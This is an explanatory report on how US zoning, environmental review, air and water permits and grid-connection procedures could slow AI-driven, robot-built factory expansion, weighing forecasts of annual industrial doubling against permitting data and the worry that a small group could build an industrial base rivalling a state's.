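# Permits, Zoning and Grid Connection Delays as Limits on Rapid Factory Construction

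## What a factory needs before it can lawfully run

A new factory needs land zoned for industry, permits for what it releases into the air and water, approval of its building plans, a connection to the power grid and a final inspection. Different bodies grant these permissions on their own timetables, and collecting them all can take years. These delays could limit how fast industry grows once AI systems can control robots well enough to do all the work of building and running a factory. Factories could then make the robots and machines for more factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, tentatively estimates that industrial capacity would at first double about once a year.

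What a factory needs before it can lawfully run affects who could gain from rapid industrial growth. One fear about advanced AI is that a small group in control of it could build an industrial base to rival a state's. Until now, any such group has needed many workers, engineers and managers, who could refuse, strike or disclose the plan. Robots would remove much of that dependence, and an industrial base that doubled every year would be about a thousand times its starting size after ten years. This outcome is very sensitive to the doubling time, which is how long the base takes to build a second one of equal capacity. If waiting for permits and grid connections added two years to each doubling, the base would grow only about tenfold over the same ten years.

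Permits would also keep the group dependent on outsiders. To apply, it would have to tell officials where each plant will stand, what it will emit and how much power it will draw, and those officials could often refuse. Forethought writes of a nation that leads in AI and robotics. A nation can rewrite its own permitting laws, but a private group would have to win over the government to change them. The same approvals might therefore stop a private group while barely slowing a state.

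### The approvals, step by step

This section uses an imaginary robot factory as its example. The factory covers 50 hectares of former farmland at the edge of an American town and draws 60 megawatts (MW) of power. It has machining halls, electric furnaces, a paint line and emergency diesel generators. It is a greenfield project, meaning that the site had no earlier factory. The bodies named below are American; other countries divide the work differently but require broadly the same things.

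The builder starts with zoning. A factory cannot go on land zoned for farming until the town board or city council rezones it. This is the most open-ended decision in the sequence, because elected members vote on it and can reject it over traffic, noise or the character of the place. A builder who buys land already zoned for heavy industry can often avoid this vote. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a 2022 commentary from a Washington think tank, gives the example of Malta, New York, now the site of a GlobalFoundries chip plant, where a protracted zoning change by two town boards delayed early development. Small towns can also be slow because they are small. In 2022 Malta's local administrators were working through the plant's construction permits in a makeshift trailer office.

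Whether a plant faces an environmental review depends largely on whether a federal agency has a decision to make about it. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their own actions and to inform the public about them. Its longest form of review, the environmental impact statement (EIS), applies only to some projects with federal involvement. Federal funding can be enough to bring a project under NEPA. CSIS expected the law to cover every chip plant that took subsidies under the 2022 CHIPS Act, though Congress later exempted many of them. NEPA does not itself forbid a factory, but the agency can refuse the permit or grant that the builder requested, and opponents can sue if they think the review is inadequate. A privately financed plant on dry private land may need no NEPA review, although some states, including California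 and New York, have their own review laws that cover local decisions such as rezoning. Design work and state permit applications can continue during a federal review, but the agency cannot make its decision until the review is finished.

State and local agencies issue most environmental permits, including many that federal law requires. The US Environmental Protection Agency's proposed rule *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) describes New Source Review, the main federal programme for air permits. Where the air meets federal standards, a new plant counts as a major source if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons in certain listed industries. Where the air falls short of the standards, the threshold is 100 tons or lower. A major source needs its permit before construction begins, and the agency can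 refuse it or require stricter pollution controls. Smaller sources may need a minor permit, whose terms vary by state, or no permit. The robot plant runs on grid electricity, so it could well stay below the major-source threshold, but it might cross it if the builder installed gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

Since 1978 EPA has let builders of major sources order equipment, clear and grade the land and store materials on site before they have a permit, at their own risk. They may not lay foundations, bury pipes or put up permanent structures that the emitting equipment needs. The agency worried that officials would find it hard to refuse a permit once a half-built plant stood idle, a "white elephant" in the words of one early memo. In May 2026 EPA proposed letting builders construct parts that emit nothing, such as concrete pads, utility lines and some buildings,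 before they have the permit.

Water permits cover the used water that a plant discharges and any wetland or stream that the builder fills while levelling the ground. A state agency usually handles discharges, and the Army Corps of Engineers, a federal body, handles most filling. Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026) explains that a federal agency may not permit an activity that could cause a discharge into federally protected waters unless the state certifies it or waives the right to, and that Congress gave states at most one year to act. On 2 December, EPA (2026) announced a final rule that confines the state's review to water quality and stops states from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit, which could restart the one-year clock. Air applications, water applications and power studies can all proceed at the same time.

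The city or county building department issues the building permit after checking the drawings against structural, electrical and fire codes. Its staff have much less discretion than a town board. They can reject a design that breaks the code, which the builder can then correct and resubmit, but they cannot reject a compliant one because neighbours oppose the factory. The builder needs fairly complete drawings before applying, so this step tends to come late, though many departments will approve the foundations first and the rest afterwards.

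The builder arranges electricity with the local utility, ideally starting in the first week, since the utility's studies do not depend on the other permits. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) summarises the most complete American procedures in seven phases. After an informal discussion, the customer files an application with a deposit. The utility screens it for feasibility, studies the effect on the wider system (overloaded lines, voltage, stability), and then works out the detailed engineering of the substation and other equipment. Construction and testing begin only after the two sides sign an agreement. A utility generally has a duty to serve customers in its territory, so it is less likely to refuse outright than to offer less power, a later date or a large bill for new equipment.

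Inspectors check what the builder has built, so each inspection must wait for the work it covers. They look at reinforcing steel before concrete covers it and at wiring before the walls close. At the end, the building department, usually with the fire authority, issues a certificate of occupancy. Without it, the owner may not lawfully use the building, even if the robots inside are ready to run. Utilities commonly wait for the electrical sign-off before switching on the supply.

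Only some of the steps have to happen in a fixed order. The building permit has to wait for rezoning, and occupancy approval comes last. In between, a well-organised builder can pursue the air permit, the water permits and the power connection at the same time, while suppliers make the machines.

### Process delay, physical lead time and the critical path

Getting a factory to the point where it can lawfully run involves both process delay and physical lead time. Process delay is time the builder spends waiting for a permission, study or agreement while no physical obstacle stops the work. Physical lead time is the time it takes to make, deliver, build, install and test things, regardless of legal requirements. A power connection involves both. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) cites American Transmission Company, a grid owner, which expects to spend 6 to 18 months planning and studying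 a new load, then 18 to 60 months on construction if the job needs a line extension. The planning and study time is process delay. The construction time is mostly physical lead time, but a new line usually crosses other people's land, so some of those months may be spent getting permission.

A process delay postpones a factory's opening only if it lengthens the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines when the project finishes. Adding up the delays therefore does not give the total time lost. Suppose the robot plant needs a large forging press that takes three years from order to delivery. The permits take two years, and the builder then needs one year to put up the hall. Installing and testing the press takes another six months. If the builder orders the press on the first day, the hall and press are both ready after three years, and the plant opens after three and a half.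 Without the permits, the hall would be ready after one year but would stand empty for two until the press arrived, and the plant would still open after three and a half years.

With P for the permits, B for building the hall, M for the machine and I for installation, the opening time is

T = max(P + B, M) + I

and the effect of the permit depends on M:

| Press arrives after | Opening with a two-year permit | Opening with no permit | Time the permit costs |
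|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | none |
| 2 years | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 1 year | 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 2 years |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern matters for factories that copy themselves. The faster robots make the machines, the more the two-year permit wait delays the opening. A permitting system that adds little delay today, because manufacturers are waiting for equipment anyway, could become the main limit once equipment is quick to make.

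For the permits to add no delay, as in the first row, the builder must also order an expensive press before knowing whether the plant will be approved. A builder who waits for the permits before ordering gets the press after five years and opens after five and a half, so the permits delay the opening by the full two years.

The formula adds P and B because it assumes that the builder cannot legally put up the hall until the permits are issued. The EPA restriction on foundations has this effect for major sources of air pollution. The law firm Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026) notes that these air permits often take a year or more and can delay the whole project. If the builder could finish the hall while the application was pending, the plant in the last row would open after two and a half years instead of three and a half,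 even if the permits took just as long.

### Connecting a factory and connecting a power plant

The robot plant needs a large-load connection, which means permission and equipment for a big electricity user to draw power from the grid. The best-known figures on American grid delays come from a separate process, the generator interconnection queue, which lists proposed power plants and batteries waiting to be studied and approved to supply power to a transmission grid.

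Before connecting a factory, engineers check whether lines and power stations together can supply it, whereas for a power plant they check whether the surrounding lines can carry its output away. Factories normally receive what the industry calls firm service. According to Kahrl and Frick, this means the utility works out how much generation and wire it needs to meet the new demand in every hour of the year, and builds whatever is missing. A generator can choose a lesser service, under which it feeds the grid only when there is room, in exchange for a cheaper and perhaps faster connection, but electricity users have historically had no such choice.

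Generators and factories also connect to the grid under different rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. It gave generators a standard connection procedure in 2003 and overhauled it in 2023, with group studies and penalties for late studies. Factories have long counted as retail customers, and states regulate retail service. Even data centres, the largest new users, have generally secured power from their local utility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026). Thomas and Matevosyan found that connection procedures for loads vary widely between utilities and that many are ad hoc.

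Utilities designed most of their load procedures for customers below 50 to 100 MW, so the robot plant's 60 MW request would look fairly ordinary beside a data centre asking for a gigawatt. The plant would still compete for engineers' time with data-centre developers, some of whom file several applications for one facility. It may also be large enough to fall under new federal rules. FERC began work on them after the Department of Energy proposed reforms in October 2025 for loads above 20 MW, and it lists manufacturing facilities among the customers concerned. In June 2026 the commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their terms for large loads. Wilson and Li (2026) report in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that the orders set the threshold at 50 MW for customers connected above 69 kilovolts, and that FERC wants studies done in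 60 to 90 days. The robot plant would be covered if it connected above that voltage.

The two systems may be converging. *Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia and colleagues) points out that grid operators built their study methods around generators and around demand that grew gradually, and that large single customers fit neither. PJM, one of the six operators, wanted to be able to cut power to large loads that bring no matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A month later, PJM proposed to study large loads and generators together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

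Until something like that takes effect, how long power plants wait is a poor estimate of how long a factory will wait. But Kahrl and Frick observe that in some places the generator process may be the main bottleneck for loads, because a utility short of generating capacity cannot promise firm service to a new factory until new power plants have come through their queue.

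## Three views of what sets the pace of factory building

People who write about rapid industrial growth disagree about what limits how fast new factories open. Some think delays in permits, zoning and grid connection would slow even a builder with unlimited cheap labour. Others see these delays as a political choice that governments will reverse once growth is valuable enough. Still others think equipment, components and skilled workers run short first, so faster permits would change little. Many of these writers are discussing AI data centres, whose well-funded builders are already in a hurry.

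### Process as a real brake

Economists who discuss regulation as a limit on AI-driven growth mostly mean rules on AI itself. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weigh nine objections to the idea that AI could raise world economic growth to 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. The first is that governments might prevent such growth even if it were technically possible, because they fear the technology, worry about legal liability or are alarmed by a visible accident. They could restrict the largest training runs, forbid unsupervised AI in courtrooms and hospitals, or use intellectual property law to keep data out of training. Erdil and Besiroglu think such restrictions could be enough to prevent explosive growth, but would generally need lasting coordination between countries.

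Factory permits would restrain growth differently from rules on AI training, and in some ways more durably. Permit requirements already exist, so nobody has to negotiate a treaty or pass a new law. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect rules on AI training to become harder to enforce over time, because better software and cheaper chips let developers do the same work with less hardware. A steelworks remains hard to overlook because it stays in one place, draws a lot of power and needs road or rail access.

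Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) replies to Erdil and Besiroglu. Hammond expects AI to speed growth up, perhaps dramatically, but finds it hard to imagine current institutions surviving even a fraction of the pace that explosive growth implies. Erdil and Besiroglu had cited China's sustained growth of about 10% a year as a precedent for very fast growth. Hammond answers that China started from a much lower base. In Hammond's comparison, a person can survive a car going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. Hammond therefore argues that anyone who expects growth to break through regulatory bottlenecks is implicitly forecasting "massive property rights violations" and a change of institutional regime.

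That charge is easy to apply to a factory, since rezoning votes, lawsuits over environmental reviews and landowners' consent to power lines all give other people a say. Much of a builder's wait comes from those people exercising their rights. To remove that wait, a government would have to take those rights away from people who can vote against it.

Recent writers have made a similar case about American infrastructure. RealClearMarkets' *Why the AI Race Is Being Lost in the File Cabinet* (2026), an opinion piece, puts the average time to permit and build a major interstate transmission line at seven to ten years, and says that approval of a small nuclear reactor or a large geothermal plant can take nearly as long. The transmission figure covers both permitting and construction, so it does not show how much of that time is due to permitting delays. But a factory that needs such a line would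 have to wait for both stages.

Delay can also kill a project. According to the Washington Examiner's *The AI boom is about to meet America’s old-fashioned infrastructure bust*, a data centre that makes financial sense at current power and construction prices will not after three years of permitting review and grid delays. The column compares data centres with the $42 billion federal programme for rural broadband, which began in 2021 with both money and demand in place but was only starting to be carried out five years later. It attributes such delays more to fear than to regulation. If that is right, repealing rules would not be enough to get things built.

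Local opposition gives some support to this. Latitude Media's *As ChatGPT turns three, something is amiss at the AI-energy nexus* cites a count by the research firm Data Center Watch of at least 16 data-centre projects, together worth $64 billion, that local officials had delayed or blocked because of opposition. Officials in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho are taking up moratoria that slow or stop new developments pre-emptively. Opposition has also emerged in Chile and Brazil as residents learned about relaxed environmental permitting. Governments that loosen their rules to attract builders may therefore provoke some of the resistance they hoped to avoid.

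In *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado offers a reason why AI could not speed all this up. Dourado argues that computers, the internet and mobile phones failed to produce broad economic growth because they did not touch the main bottlenecks in several of the largest industries. The examples include land-use rules, obstacles to energy and transport projects, and clinical trials, whose cost has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Removing such bottlenecks takes "grueling, messy, human" work, which a smarter machine does not do.

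Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a more general economic reason. They model production as a set of tasks and find that, within tasks, machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. The main gain from automation therefore comes from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. The tasks that stay slow are "weak links" that hold back production as a whole. Jones and Tonetti discuss automation in general, but a town board's vote fits their description well because the law reserves it for people, however capable robots become.

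The same reasoning is especially relevant to a small private group that hopes to build an industrial base quickly. Sceptics of that scenario can put their case in four premises:

1. A factory needs permissions before it can lawfully run.
2. Those permissions take years.
3. AI labour cannot shorten them.
4. Building without them exposes the builder.

If all four hold, the group cannot grow rapidly in secret. It can either apply for permits, which means building only as fast as the permitting system allows and telling officials what it is doing, or build illegally and risk losing everything it has put into the site.

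The third premise can hold even if AI is useful in permitting. An AI system might draft an air permit application in an afternoon and answer an engineer's questions within minutes. Other people would still control the rest of the schedule, such as the public comment period, the next board meeting, the utility's study queue or the court's calendar. An agency could use AI to speed up its own work, but that decision is up to the agency.

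The fourth premise is that authorities or outsiders will learn that an unpermitted site exists or is operating (detection), and that authorities will then respond with a fine, stop-work order, disconnection or closure (enforcement). The argument needs both, because detection alone doesn't stop the group from using the site. Even a fine may not stop a group rich enough to pay it.

### Delay as a political choice

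People who expect growth to outrun permitting usually start from what industry could physically do. In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use two methods to estimate that each doubling would take about one year. Both methods assume today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI to control the robots.

The derivation they trust more asks how fast existing factories and machines could produce more factories and machines. In 2022, American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value. (The note prints billions, but it must mean trillions.) If all of that value took the form of new capital, then

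doubling time = capital ÷ value produced per year = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the figure, which leaves out the cost of human labour. Labour is very roughly half the cost of making physical capital, but they think that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. Complex factories often take over a year to build, but they treat this as a small factor because determined builders have finished very ambitious ones in less. Finally, they suggest that highly capable AI could get more out of the same equipment, dividing the doubling time by two to four, which accounts for most of the reduction from two years to one.

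The other derivation asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would put in three times the hours, and with AI directing it as well as the best workers, it might do twice as much in each hour. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000,

doubling time = cost of robot ÷ value of its work per year = 100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 5 months

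Davidson and Hadshar consider a five-month doubling time for robots too fast, mainly because of the factories. The price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the plant that made it, since the owner spreads that cost over many years. If the owner normally spreads it over ten years but the robot population doubles in one, that part of the robot's cost becomes ten times as large. A five-month doubling would also require building new factories in weeks, which would be hugely expensive and might not be possible. These problems are smaller at a doubling time of around two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AI could replace the human design and management work that may make up half the cost of a robot.

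Neither derivation includes time for permits. The appendix gives a looser real-world estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". It notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled in number about every two years while they were in demand. The factories that made them presumably needed permits too.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar result from much more detailed data. Binder uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and what equipment and buildings each one held. Together, the tables give the inputs needed to make every product. Steel, for instance, needs ore, coal, electricity and a mill, and the mill needs steel and machinery. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest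 rate at which such an economy can grow. Binder replaces workers with robots and computers in the list of inputs and finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate, because they make up only a small share of output. The economy would still double every 20 months if people consumed half of what it produced. Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes few robots and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

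Binder argues that competition would lead governments to allow this. Regulations "will undoubtedly slow deployment", Binder writes, but stopping it entirely would be very hard, because someone could build an automated economy almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. If one American state regulates the robots away, the factories will be built in neighboring states, and "the permissive states collect the windfall". If the United States gives up the technology and China does not, China will soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots. The agreement would also get harder to keep, since any country that broke it would be vastly richer within a few years. In an economy that doubles annually, a two-year lead means four times the production, including of weapons.

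Binder writes about laws that keep robots out, but slow permits would face the same pressure. A state that takes four years to approve a factory could lose it to a state that takes one, and a government that feared losing a war would have a strong reason to stop waiting for zoning boards. Some governments could do this more easily than others. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether they could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the race for industrial dominance.

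Erdil and Besiroglu also take this view, though they take the regulatory objection seriously. Their main historical example is England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped proliferation, than like nuclear energy regulation. They judge it "unlikely" that regulating the training and deployment of AI will block explosive growth.

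That verdict is compatible with long permitting delays. Growth of 30% a year means doubling about every 2.6 years. An industrial base that could physically double in one year would still just pass the 30% threshold if permits added another year and a half each time. After ten years it would be 16 times its original size, compared with about a thousand times without the permit delays. An economist could fairly call both cases explosive, but the gap between them matters a great deal to someone worried about a small group overtaking a state.

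The growth models do not settle how much delay would remain, because they were not built to predict what governments will do. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), part of the technical series behind the essay, Binder assumes for the fastest schedules that AI removes all regulatory time. Yet according to Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, roughly annual doubling holds even under "heavy regulation". Grilo (2026), introducing that interview in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The claim that governments would stop holding up construction has to rest on Binder's argument about competition.

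### Equipment and skilled labour as the tighter limit

People who hold the third view expect whole industries to resemble the robot plant with the three-year forging press, where the permits are ready before the equipment. This view can be right even if permits are slow.

American data centres offer a partial test, since the federal government has been trying to speed up their approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble Is Getting Closer to Popping* says the administration is opening federal land to data centres and power plants and fast-tracking permits and environmental reviews. It nevertheless warns that tariffs and a fall in the number of migrants could set the AI companies back. Faster permits don't lower the cost of imported equipment, which tariffs raise, or replace the migrant workers on whom American construction relies heavily.

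*AI in 2026*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes the case about components. It lists generators and cooling units among the most important of the dozens of industrial inputs to a data centre. A delay in any of these inputs can push back the whole project. It also warns of shortages of skilled labour. Many AI companies buy from the same suppliers, which must themselves decide how many new factories to build. A buyer can pay extra to move up the queue, but the total number of generators available is still limited by what the suppliers can make.

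Kahn makes a similar point about the grid in the newsletter article *The Bottleneck You Can't Code Your Way Out Of*. Demand for high-capacity transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, and Kahn argues that a new factory cannot close such a gap and that nobody can train certified high-voltage electricians in three months. Kahn also describes projects that would take only 12 to 18 months to build but have not started because their developers cannot secure a grid connection. These cases do not clearly support any single view, since a grid connection can be late because the utility has not finished its study, because the transformer has not arrived, or for both reasons.

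Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger computing projects take significantly longer to go from start to use. Investors unsure of their returns will also prefer to expand in steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next. Both effects would slow expansion even if every permit were granted immediately.

In an economy that builds its own robots, some of these shortages would disappear. Robots that could do an electrician's work would end the shortage of electricians and make migration policy much less important. Shortages of specialised equipment would be harder to end. One reader of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) suggested that the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital might be cutting-edge chip production, a very complex industry with long lead times, but doubted that it would prevent a fairly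 fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the required capital to hold back an economy already arranged for growth, and that producers could make up for long lead times by expanding the industry. The reader was not persuaded that more spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and thought chip production might limit growth after the fourth doubling, if not before the first.

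Binder also gives a broader reply in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, attributing the multi-year waits for transformers and turbines to "queue depth, not build time". More factories making this equipment would therefore shorten the waits, but only if those factories could be built quickly, and they would need permits and grid connections of their own.

### What divides the three views

People have done little work to settle this. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* complains that discussions of what might slow the real-world effects of very advanced AI tend to stay at the level of economic measures such as GDP growth, and that almost nobody is working through the bottlenecks concretely. For permits and grid connections, the disagreement comes down to five questions:

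- **How long are the delays?** A decade for an interstate power line says little about an ordinary factory on land already zoned for industry. The waits may also differ a great deal between the United States, Europe and China, which matters for Binder's argument that builders will go wherever approval is easiest.
- **How much of the build time do they explain?** If equipment usually arrives later than the permits, those who blame equipment are right, at least about today's factories.
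- **Do they compound?** Each doubling might have to wait for its own permits. If builders can get many sites approved in advance, the wait might only postpone the start.
- **Will states waive them?** Binder needs only a few capable governments to say yes. The four-premise argument about small groups needs only the government where the group is building to say no, and a government might well waive the rules for its own projects while keeping them for everyone else.
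- **Would anyone notice a builder who ignored them?** A large plant with its own power supply is hard to hide, but not every factory has to be large. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* calculated that machinery built at a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks. If that worked, the early generations might fit inside buildings that already have their permits.

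## Permits, zoning and environmental review in the United States

The best national figures on permitting delays in the United States are for environmental impact statements, which most private factories never need. Factories need approvals from states, counties and towns, but no federal agency publishes national figures on how long those take for industrial projects. Estimates of permitting time for an ordinary factory therefore have to rely on scattered evidence.

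### When a factory needs a federal review

The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) explains that NEPA covers "major federal actions" over which an agency has some discretion. For a factory, the action is usually a federal permit, federal funding or a right of way across federal land. A plant does not fall under the law just because it is large or polluting.

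Even a heavily polluting plant may not need a NEPA review. States issue most environmental permits, and a state's decision is generally not a federal action subject to NEPA, even when the state applies federal law. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, a 2022 blog post about chip plants, put EPA's share of environmental permits below 5%. In 1974 Congress also exempted decisions under the Clean Air Act, so an air permit does not require a NEPA review even if EPA issues it. A privately financed factory is most likely to trigger a review by filling a wetland or stream, which may require a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers.

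When the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies, the agency chooses between three levels of review. Types of action that normally do little environmental harm fall under a categorical exclusion and need no detailed study. An environmental assessment is a shorter study of whether the effects could be significant. If they could, the agency prepares an environmental impact statement (EIS). The Congressional Research Service estimates that at least 95% of actions fall under exclusions, about 4% need an assessment and 1% or less need an EIS.

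Those shares cover more than 100,000 federal actions a year, many of them minor, so they are not the odds for a factory. CSIS expected chip plants would not qualify for an exclusion. For a large plant that needs a federal decision, the chance of a long review is much higher than 1%.

### How long impact statements take

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, has timed 1,903 impact statements that federal agencies completed between 2010 and 2024. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) measures from the notice of intent, in which an agency announces that it is starting an EIS, to the final statement:

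| Year of final statement | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Reviews became much faster over these five years, though not steadily. Review times also vary widely. Of the 1,903 statements, 542 took two years or less, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

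Quoted figures for the same procedure differ so much because very long reviews raise the average more than the median. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reports a White House Council of Economic Advisers estimate that recent environmental impact statements took 4.2 years on average. CEQ's figures for 2021 to 2024 show a median of 2.5 years and an average of 3.8, measured to the record of decision, the document in which the agency announces its choice.

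For a single factory, the median is the better guide. But a builder who needed an EIS for each of a hundred factories could expect several to be delayed for many years. If one of those made parts for the other factories, they would be delayed too.

CEQ's figures could understate or overstate the process delay for any one project. They start at the notice of intent, so they leave out the months or years a builder spends surveying the site, designing the plant and preparing an application. A statutory deadline gives agencies a reason to lengthen that earlier period, because the time limit runs only from the date they publish the notice. The figures in the table also stop before the record of decision, which typically came 2.8 months later, although the rules required a wait of only 30 days.

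On the other hand, CEQ did not subtract pauses, so time lost when a company ran short of money or redesigned its project still counts as part of the review. Applicants therefore caused some of the apparent government delay. CEQ could not separate the two because agencies have not consistently recorded when work stopped or why.

None of these figures is specific to factories. The 1,903 statements include land management plans and government rules as well as large infrastructure projects, and CEQ does not break them down by type.

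The figures also count only finished reviews. Those for 2024 include an EIS begun in 2012 and finished in 2024, but omit one begun in 2022 and still unfinished. The figures therefore cannot yet show the effect of the deadlines Congress set in June 2023, which are two years for an EIS and one year for an assessment. CEQ suggests using survival analysis, which would follow all the reviews begun in a given year, including those still under way.

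The rules have changed again since the period covered by CEQ's data. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard* records that CEQ withdrew all its binding NEPA regulations in April 2025. In July 2025 Congress let applicants pay 125% of the cost of a review in exchange for a deadline of one year for an EIS or 180 days for an assessment. A review begun immediately under this option could run until mid-2026, so completion times for 2025 would mostly reflect the older rules.

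Much less is known about the shorter reviews, for which CEQ says no comprehensive government-wide data exist. The Department of Transportation reports an average of 9.6 months for environmental assessments that it both started and finished between 2021 and 2023. This average understates how long the assessments take because it excludes any still unfinished at the end of 2023.

### Air and water permits

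A factory that needs no NEPA review may still need an air permit before construction begins. For a major source in an area that meets federal air standards, the Clean Air Act requires the permitting agency to approve or reject a completed application within a year. Here too, the official time limit excludes earlier steps. The applicant may first have to collect up to a year of air-quality measurements and model how the plant's emissions will spread, and the agency can ask for more information before it accepts the application as complete.

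A 2017 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found that permitting could take 12 to 18 months for larger chip plants, according to CSIS, and identified the Clean Air Act's construction and operating permits as the main obstacle. This is the best figure for a manufacturing industry, but it is nearly ten years old and covers one industry that uses a lot of hazardous chemicals. It is consistent with Jenner & Block's more recent remark that major air permits often take a year or more. Neither source gives an average across all factories, and there is no comparable national figure for the minor permits that smaller plants need.

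Delays this long are expensive even when the agency eventually approves the project. CSIS cites estimates that each year of delay can add as much as 5% to the cost of a large infrastructure project. At that rate, delay would add about $1 billion a year to the $20 billion that Intel planned to invest in Ohio.

A builder can sometimes avoid the major permit, and so start sooner, by accepting legally binding limits on emissions. For example, the robot plant's owner might agree to run the diesel generators for only a few hours a month. Oregon also lets established plants change their operations without a new review as long as the whole site stays under an emissions limit. CSIS notes that such schemes apply only to existing sites, so they would help a company expand a plant but not start a greenfield one.

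EPA has focused on letting construction begin earlier. In September 2025 it told air officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, that the chip maker TSMC could put up non-emitting parts of a building before it had a permit. The rule EPA proposed in May 2026 would apply a similar approach nationally. The older restriction on foundations and permanent structures remains in the regulations until a final rule replaces it.

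The change could save months. Suppose the air permit takes 15 months, the middle of the range for chip plants, and the hall takes 12 months to build. If the builder has to wait for the permit, the hall is ready after 27 months. If the builder can do nine months of the work while the application is pending, the hall is ready after 18 months.

A wetlands permit can require anything from a brief check to a review lasting years. The Army Corps approves some types of work in advance through nationwide permits, which for commercial development usually cover the loss of up to half an acre of wetland. Filling more than that requires an individual permit, for which the Corps consults the public, considers other sites or designs and carries out a NEPA review.

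The most widely quoted durations for federal wetland permits come from a 2002 study that Justice Antonin Scalia cited in *Rapanos v. United States* (2006). Applicants spent an average of 788 days obtaining an individual permit and 313 days obtaining a nationwide one, including application preparation. These figures are too old to describe current practice. Fewer sites now need a permit because in *Sackett v. EPA* (2023) the Supreme Court limited federal protection to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to certain rivers, lakes and other waters. Builders with many possible sites can often avoid this delay by choosing a dry one.

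### Zoning, building permits and local refusal

Rezoning normally requires a review by planning staff, public notice, at least one hearing and a vote by elected officials. These steps commonly take several months even when nobody objects, because boards meet on a fixed schedule and have to announce hearings in advance. Contested cases can take much longer. There is no national dataset on how long industrial rezonings take, and an average would be of limited use because it would leave out projects that officials rejected or builders abandoned.

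Building permits are more predictable. Some states set deadlines. Texas, for instance, generally gives a city 45 days to approve or reject an application, or to explain in writing why it cannot. A building permit is unlikely to delay a large factory by years, though there are again no national figures for industrial buildings.

Refusal threatens a project more than slow paperwork does, and the best evidence comes from data centres. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that disputes over them broke out in hundreds of American towns in one year. In Heatmap's polling, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

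Some local governments have responded with temporary moratoria, usually while officials write stricter rules. A moratorium can stop a project that complies with every existing rule, and it can delay many builders at once, whereas a permit refusal affects one site.

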